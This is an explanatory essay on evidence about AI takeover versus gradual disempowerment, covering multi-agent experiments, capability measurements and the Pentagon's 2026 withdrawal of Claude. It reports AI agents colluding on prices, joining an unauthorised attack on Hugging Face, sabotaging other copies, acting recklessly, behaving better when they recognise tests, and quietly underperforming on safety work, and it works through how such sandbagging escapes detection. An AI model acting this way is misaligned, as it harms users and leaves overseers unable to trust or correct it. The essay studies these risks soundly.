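Both pictures rest partly on claims about how AI agents behave, and researchers can test some of these claims, although nobody can run an experiment on gradual disempowerment itself. The single-agent picture requires an AI that would act against people to reach a goal. In the embedded-power picture, groups of agents do much of the work of institutions, and some people hope that large numbers of agents will restrain each other. Most tests so far have been simulations lasting a few hours, and the companies that build the models ran many of the tests.

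### What large teams can do

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026, dozens of AI agents at Anthropic rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents took 11 days, with some direction from a researcher, and Anthropic reported that they proved 29,500 smaller theorems in the process.

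*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second attempt by 1,000 agents, all running an early version of that model. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 results from the first attempt, but no researcher directed them. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team, with a proof one-seventh as long.

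*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how the lead managed the work. The lead first spread the helpers evenly over the 60 statements. After 27 minutes they had proved three, so it set aside 47 that helpers considered too hard and moved nearly all the helpers to the remaining ten. Later, helpers began to create their own tasks without waiting for orders. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to the hardest part, which one agent had given a less than 1 per cent chance of being proved. They split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it.

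Earlier teams had failed for ordinary organisational reasons. In the first attempts at the September proof, agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. When Martin and colleagues put 100 agents on one computer, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power. The successful team also had the advantage of using Lean to check immediately whether a piece of work was correct. Few institutions have such a check, and a ministry drafting a law has none.

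In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) compared 180 arrangements of agents at Google. Working as a team greatly improved results on tasks that agents could do in parallel, but made them worse when each step depended on the one before.

The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) support the same conclusion. In one, 45 agents sharing a forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266, or about ten per million tokens (short pieces of text) produced, compared with about three per million for agents working separately. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were in code that the separate agents had no instructions to search, and without those the two methods were about equally efficient. Other teams, of 10 to 80 agents, had 12 hours to build a computer game. All the games were bad. Agents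 running older models made conflicting changes and then abandoned them, while agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mostly by sharing very few files.

None of this is evidence that power will be dispersed. The thousand agents all used the same model and worked for one company. They could reach the model only through a gateway the company controlled, so closing it would have stopped them all. Even with many workers, a team like this may have only one decision-maker, and a government that relied on it would depend on a single supplier.

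### Copies, debates and groups

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents in an early version of Anthropic's game test started at the same time, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. Another group was free to build anything impressive, and more than half of its members made one of two kinds of program. Such similarity is harmless until the agents share a resource. In one run, they sent a computing system 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

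Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. But if most banks used the same model, a habit like this could cause the kind of correlated failure Christiano fears.

A single model can also contain some of the variety people hope to get from a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind the claim that reasoning models debate with themselves. Models first trained on text written as conversations then improved at reasoning substantially faster than models first trained on monologues.

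Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on these experiments, see the results as support for their plural view of AI. But the results fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, because if one model can conduct the debate by itself, its developer can get the benefit of several perspectives without building a society of agents.

Groups of AI agents may do worse than a single agent. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make decisions, such as whom to hire, and divided the relevant facts among the members. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong choice, and only individual members knew the decisive ones. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

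Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes research at Emory and Stanford in which teams of AI agents did worse than their best member, even after learning which member that was. They averaged the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. These results give an institution a practical reason to share all its information with one system, and that system's influence would grow as it received more.

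### Sellers that stop competing

Independent agents could still limit each other's power if they competed. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market from earlier work by Lin and colleagues. Two AI sellers, whose only aim is profit, each make two goods. Every round, they decide how much of each to produce, without talking to each other.

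Lin and colleagues' version shows why the sellers might divide the market between them. The price of each good is

price = 100 − (total output / 2)

One seller can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other seller has the opposite costs. If each maximizes its own profit given what the other produces, both goods sell for 63.33 and each seller earns 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good and produces the most profitable amount, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Either seller could earn more in a single round by entering the other's market, so the arrangement lasts only if neither does.

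Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash as sellers, in all six pairings, and ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. The first set had no restrictions. The second added a written ban on collusion to the sellers' instructions. Under the third, a program monitored the market and applied a published scale of penalties, which rose from warnings to fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit and then to temporary suspension. The researchers graded collusion by how far the sellers specialised in and dominated one good, compared with ordinary competition.

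| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Published penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers colluded more with it than without it. Penalties worked much better, but not because the sellers became honest. The program imposed 427 fines, and it took action against sellers in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect penalties to deter a purely selfish seller when

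chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

In Lin and colleagues' market, sellers each earn an extra 356 a round by dividing the goods. A fine of 35 per cent would take 630 of a seller's 1,800, so it would deter the seller only if the chance of being fined were at least 56 per cent. With a fine of 100 per cent, a 20 per cent chance would be enough.

Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs, which counts against the hope that diversity alone will keep AI systems in check. These markets had only two sellers, but Anthropic saw similar behaviour in a pricing game with three to eight. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

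The grades in the two-seller study measure how the sellers divide the market, not how much buyers pay. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, one seller often settled at about 80 units of a good and the other at 5. The formula gives a price of 57.50 for that output, lower than under ordinary competition. Buyers would benefit until the dominant seller decided to produce less.

The program that imposed the penalties also monitored some of the measures that the researchers used to judge its success, so sellers who found another way to collude might have avoided both the penalties and detection by the researchers. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, propose this kind of enforcement for the world that the patchwork AGI hypothesis predicts, but an experiment with two sellers under perfect surveillance is very different from that world.

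### When a team ignores the member who refuses

A team may do things that its members would refuse to do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Two were software projects, and ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. On average, the teams served the business goals better but followed the model's ethical guidelines less closely.

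In one case, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. Infobae reports that the single agent recognised that the most profitable approach was predatory lending and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, each out of 1. The team of agents designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Division of labour explains part of the difference, because an agent that only estimates revenue has little reason to think about the borrowers. Agents that went along with the task also stopped emailing colleagues who refused and finished the proposal without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the chance that soldiers and officials will refuse an order helps restrain a government, but refusals did not restrain these teams.

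An AI model graded the consulting proposals, but human raters found the same gap in a sample of 74. Refusals raised the single agents' ethics scores, so Shen and colleagues also compared only the proposals that attempted the job. For Claude Opus 4.1, the gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale of one to seven. According to Infobae, the gap was much smaller with the later Opus 4.5, so teams don't have to behave this way, and better training may remove much of the problem.

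In a real incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. According to Infobae's account of their findings, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised forum, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 active agents joined the attack.

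*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue". Some agents used methods that others had posted, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, and there is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. A shared forum was enough for hundreds of agents to act together in a way their developer had not intended.

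But even copies of one model don't always cooperate. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions about the same piece of software, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested began to sabotage the other copies' work. With two older models, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that rival AIs would fight rather than bargain. The truces are some evidence against that, although these agents had little to lose. The bargains were not always good for users. In several runs, the copies held a contest to decide whose version to keep, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

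### Single agents that cause harm

The behaviour of single agents bears more directly on whether an AI would act against people. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found two recurring problems: the model tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would recklessly take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic considers these cases more serious than the examples of both problems it had described before. It was judging its own model, but it has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees.

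A model may also recognise harm and still consider causing it. In Anthropic's test with conflicting instructions, an agent running Mythos Preview considered locking the other agents out. It weighed the possible harm to real colleagues against an endless fight over the software. Another agent, running Opus 4.8, sabotaged the others' work and later admitted that it had behaved badly. A developer who only asked such models whether sabotage is wrong might learn little about what they would do.

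Recklessness is dangerous in a very capable system, but it is different from wanting to run a country. These cases also do not show whether a model could prevail against a government that was trying to stop it. They give some support to the claim that an AI may harm people to reach a goal, but almost none to the claim that one AI will surpass all others.

Good test results may also be misleading if the model knows it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which models that had learned from descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. Suppose a model attacks in 20 per cent of the runs it believes are real and in 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers will measure an attack rate of 11 per cent. If it learns to recognise nine in ten, the measured rate will fall to 3.8 per cent, although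 the model is as dangerous as before.

### Slightly worse work

A model that does much of an institution's work could influence it without attacking anything, by doing some tasks less well. Pierucci and colleagues cite evaluations indicating that capable models can deliberately underperform. Suppose a company has one team doing safety research and another trying to make AI more capable, and both use the same model for equally hard coding. The model has doubts about the safety team's projects and does them slightly worse without saying so. It completes 10 per cent of the safety team's items and 16 per cent of the other team's.

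Because the model acts as if nothing is wrong, the safety team has to discover the problem itself. If the model refused openly, the team would know it needed another way to do the work.

With a gap of six percentage points, the safety team completes 10 items out of every 100 instead of 16. It therefore gets about 38 per cent less done and would need 1.6 times as many attempts to keep up with the other team. Its managers might conclude that safety research is harder, since they wouldn't normally have a matched set of tasks for comparison. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 490 independent items of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap this size.

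The same gap could contribute to lock-in. The government office that would gain $3 million over three years by replacing its AI system could use the old system to prepare for the switch. If the work should cost $2 million but the AI completes only 10 items in the time it would normally complete 16, the cost rises to $3.2 million, more than the gain, and the office keeps the old system. Both examples assume the gap exists, so they show how much it could matter but not how likely it is.

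Human staff also work less hard on projects they dislike, but different people dislike different projects, and their colleagues may notice. Copies of one model could underperform on the same kinds of projects in every office that used them. Their errors would be biased in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out, and an institution that used another copy to check the work might miss them.

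### From simulations to economies

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real society of AI agents would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, freedom to decide how to act, and a large population that interacts over a long time, and that nobody has yet built one. Anthropic's thousand agents shared a single objective, and the market experiment, in which sellers had their own objectives, included only two firms. Researchers can't predict how a large society would behave just by combining these results, because collusion between two sellers may disappear or get much worse in a market of a million.

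Tests of whole groups would still leave out the rest of society. Großmann argues that a well-behaved group of agents can have harmful effects once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. In the simulated market, no customers complained to a regulator and no new company entered to undercut the sellers. The consulting teams' proposals never reached a bank manager who might have rejected them. In a real economy, people could correct the agents' mistakes, or competition could push people to accept the most profitable proposal without reading it.

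Laboratory tests also provide very little evidence about dependence. Experiments such as the 28.7-hour proof of Fermat's theorem did not cause workers to lose their skills or offices to dismiss their staff. Researchers could end any of their simulations whenever they wanted, at almost no cost. Stopping may be much more expensive for an organisation that has spent years rebuilding its work around AI, and measuring the difference requires evidence from such organisations.

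## What measurements show about the race and about dependence

Researchers measure what AI can do much more often than how well an organisation could manage without it. Their tests of ability are mainly relevant to the idea of a single dominant agent. The evidence about dependence is more limited, and most of it is data on how many people use AI and how much they use it.

### How fast AI is improving

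METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time people took to do the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

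These figures depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR estimates by averaging the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The time horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This matters less for a race, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the ratio between the time horizons of two developers' models. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

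A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they don't, and that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in practice, based on data gathered inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives some of these figures, estimates that between March and October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

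If success falls along the usual S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, those percentages imply a time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, so Naam is right about the level of the time horizon. But the increase implies a doubling about every five months, which is still very fast. Naam finds slower growth with a stricter standard of 80 per cent success.

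METR's other major finding in November 2026 came from four of its researchers, who spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Zvi quotes their conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of tests had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

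METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

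Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but they could be accurate without contradicting its own estimate. If AI makes 44 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the company works only about 1.7 times as fast overall.

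The argument for a single dominant AI starts from the premise that AI will do the research that produces better AI. These findings support that premise, although staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and seldom works alone. The findings give weaker support to the second premise, that improvement then keeps speeding up. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

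The gains are also uneven. The measures that show acceleration in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for employees. A system would need a great deal of judgement to outwit governments. Judgement may be developing later than skills that are easier to check, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

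### Whether anyone is pulling away

Faster progress at Anthropic widens its lead only if its competitors don't also speed up. So far, their public models have kept up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at that rate. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index about a week later.

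Other rankings have different leaders. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* described a tight race in July, with Anthropic first on one index and OpenAI first on another. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later took the lead on the first index, then lost it to Fable 5.2 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

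| Ranking | Date | Leader | A close rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (61) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 (161) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | GPT-6.2 Astra (about the same) |
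| GDPx | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Even the three-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index depends on how much computing the user pays for. Fable 5.2 scores 65 at its maximum setting, but Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it scores 62, level with its rivals, at a more reasonable setting.

Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but the gap varies by task. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 a score of 53 for engineering, two points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* also reports a ranking of agents by users, in which Fable 5 scored 16.6 per cent above the average model, GPT-5.5 8.7 per cent and GLM-5.2 6.6 per cent. GLM-5.2, the best open model, was closer to GPT-5.5 than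 GPT-5.5 was to Fable 5.

An ability that one company has now is likely to be available for anyone to download within months. This makes lasting dominance through ability harder, but it offers less protection against a quick attack. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, even an eight-day lead would be enough for an attack to succeed if the attack took less than eight days longer to prepare than a defence.

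### Models the public hasn't seen

The rankings leave out unreleased models, which matter most. In early November 2026, Anthropic had at least three, and had finished training the first in July. Much of the evidence that progress has sped up comes from these models. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed.

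Secrecy can hide a large lead. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished training its model a month ago and the other finished five months ago and has kept working. The second company is about four months ahead. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, its best internal model could complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as the first company's could, yet public rankings would show a tie. If one company released its models sooner after training than the other, the rankings could also show a false lead.

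METR's access to Anthropic reduced this problem but didn't solve it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic has useful ideas that at least some of its rivals lack, though outsiders can't judge how valuable those ideas are. Kokotajlo thought this kind of private knowledge could keep a project ahead.

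They also have to trust METR more than they should need to. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that an organisation in this position can act as a check on Anthropic. METR's report includes no comparable outside study of Anthropic's competitors, so it can't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of them. OpenAI's figures suggest that its research is speeding up too, but OpenAI chose which figures to publish.

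### Use, output and dependence

AI use is growing quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that the world could soon have nearly two billion AI agents if most of them run on cheap models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 800 million a year earlier. PYMNTS reports that the trading firms Jump Trading and Balyasny use Fable 5.2. Some British members of parliament appear to write speeches with AI, and OpenAI has partnered with NATO.

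Counts of users or messages don't distinguish a pilot project that an office could cancel tomorrow from a system it could never remove. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what happens when the AI goes away. For example, a team might produce 100 reports a year before it adopts AI and 160 afterwards. If it loses the AI and falls back to 100, it has lost only the benefit. If it falls to 70, the missing 30 measure its dependence, because the team can no longer do what it once did unaided.

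A survey of OpenAI's own researchers asked what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff for the same period. People can come to value AI this highly before it outperforms them. On their own, these agents complete fewer than half of the research tasks that take two to four hours, and only a quarter of those that involve writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

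The survey is limited because its answers were hypothetical and few people use AI as heavily as OpenAI's staff. At list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Those figures were 62 and 105 per cent higher than in September. The survey also measures how much researchers want the agents, which is different from lock-in. Still, a manager who tried to remove the agents would face strong staff resistance.

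Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. At the upper figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much per release.

This gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that an invention's effects arrive long after the invention itself. The gap is less reassuring about dependence. If AI writes most of a program and people only skim the code, the company may gain little and still need AI to maintain it, because nobody on the staff fully understands it.

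Dependence on particular suppliers is hard to measure even with complete sales figures. Suppose ten banks each buy fraud detection from a different software company, and eight of those companies build on the same model. One faulty update to that model could make fraud detection fail at eight banks at once, even though the sales figures would show ten separate suppliers. To find this dependence, a regulator would have to trace each product to its model and to the data centre that runs it.

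Token counts can also mislead about which models matter most. The Decoder describes companies that use a capable model to plan a job and hand the parts to cheaper ones. Meta sells a model for such routine work at $0.10 per million input tokens. If the cheaper models do 95 per cent of the work, they look most important by token count, although the coordinating model would be harder to replace.

### Handing over judgement

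Power over institutions could also grow if the people inside them stopped thinking for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that analyses the text without showing it to anyone. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them to rank economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.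 In each case, the person could take part in the decision without their own views affecting it.

The study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone believes or does afterwards. The most common kind of severe potential, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, but vulnerability only raises the risk of disempowerment and is not disempowerment itself. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

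Some users asked what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending them. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some cases showed evidence of actual harm, such as when people sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who sends ratings could explain it. For example, if the rate stayed at 4 per cent in personal conversations and 1 per cent in technical ones, but personal conversations grew from a fifth to half of those rated, the overall rate would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent.

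Users also gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is some evidence for Davidson's worry that customers may prefer AI that flatters them. Companies that train models on such ratings could make them flatter users more. However, the ratings record how people felt at the time, and at least a few later changed their minds.

These results provide little evidence about institutions. The sample covers consumers of one company's product, so it leaves out the official who accepts an AI's assessment of a benefits claim. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment also excludes most loss of skill, so it doesn't count a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In the embedded-power picture, that driver is a good example of dependence, because whoever controls the satellites could leave the driver lost.

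Sharma and colleagues suggest how the race and dependence could be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects their members' values less well, competition will spread that work through the economy. A rate of one in 1,000 in private chats neither confirms nor refutes this. To test it, researchers would have to compare what such teams produce with what the same people would have produced without AI.

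### What forecasters expect

Forecasts could in principle cover what measurements can't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May, of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions.

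The recent record of AI forecasts suggests treating late dates with caution. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September. But Todd's examples are benchmarks and company revenue, while the panel's milestone requires success in every occupation, including those that rely on the judgement AI is slowest to acquire. People who underestimated benchmarks and revenue don't necessarily underestimate progress towards that milestone by as much.

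METR's study of Anthropic led several prominent forecasters to expect much faster change. Kokotajlo now thinks rapid feedback between AI and AI research will probably come in 2027. Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. That would leave almost no time for the four-year doubling of the world economy that he used to expect first. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half and says he thinks some people are overreacting.

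Mother Jones calls Christiano's warning an outlier and notes that such forecasts come from a small community. Many of its members read the same evidence and talk to each other, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had reached their views independently. The forecasters are responding to real measurements, but the ones that alarmed them most come from one company and remain mostly secret.

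None of these forecasts covers whether one system will dominate or many will coexist. Someone who expects AI to outperform every professional by 2047 could expect either outcome, and so could someone who expects it next year. Forecasters could more usefully estimate how many months behind the second-best developer will be when AI first automates AI research, and how long a tax office or hospital could then operate without AI.

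## Two attempts in 2026 to withdraw AI already in use

Organisations rarely find out how long they could manage without an AI system, because they rarely have to try. In 2026 the US government twice ordered limits on who could use Anthropic's models. In February it told its own departments to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon took about seven months to do so. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two new models, and within five hours nobody anywhere could use them. These cases are among the few real tests of whether people can remove AI that others already use, though they differ in too many ways to serve as a controlled comparison.

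### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

The US government and military have used Claude since 2024, according to the BBC, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools agencies used for classified work. In July 2025 the company announced a $200 million defence contract. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

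Much of Claude's work went through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used Maven to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day during the war with Iran, with AI doing work that used to take days.

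Claude had no control over weapons. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent. But because of its position, even a system that only summarises information can affect which targets a commander considers.

After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI, Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, imagined the software refusing a request during the next operation. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalls telling Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about this, and says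 leaders were alarmed to realise that they had no alternative supplier. Star and Ruhleder observed that people hardly notice infrastructure until it breaks, but the Pentagon's leaders noticed how much they relied on Claude after a question from its supplier.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were already arguing about limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that existing rules already prohibited those uses. If so, Anthropic's limits would have changed little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about whether a company or the government should set them.

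### Seven months to remove it

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it", but allowed six months for the phase-out, Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) describes the six months as the time Anthropic had to hand its services over to another provider. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms from hostile countries. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

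The formal designation followed in early March, on 3 March according to a Reuters report in Military Times, or 5 March according to CBS News and an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). In a memo dated 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. That moved the deadline from 27 August to 2 September. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products in their work for the Pentagon. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical activities with "no viable alternative".

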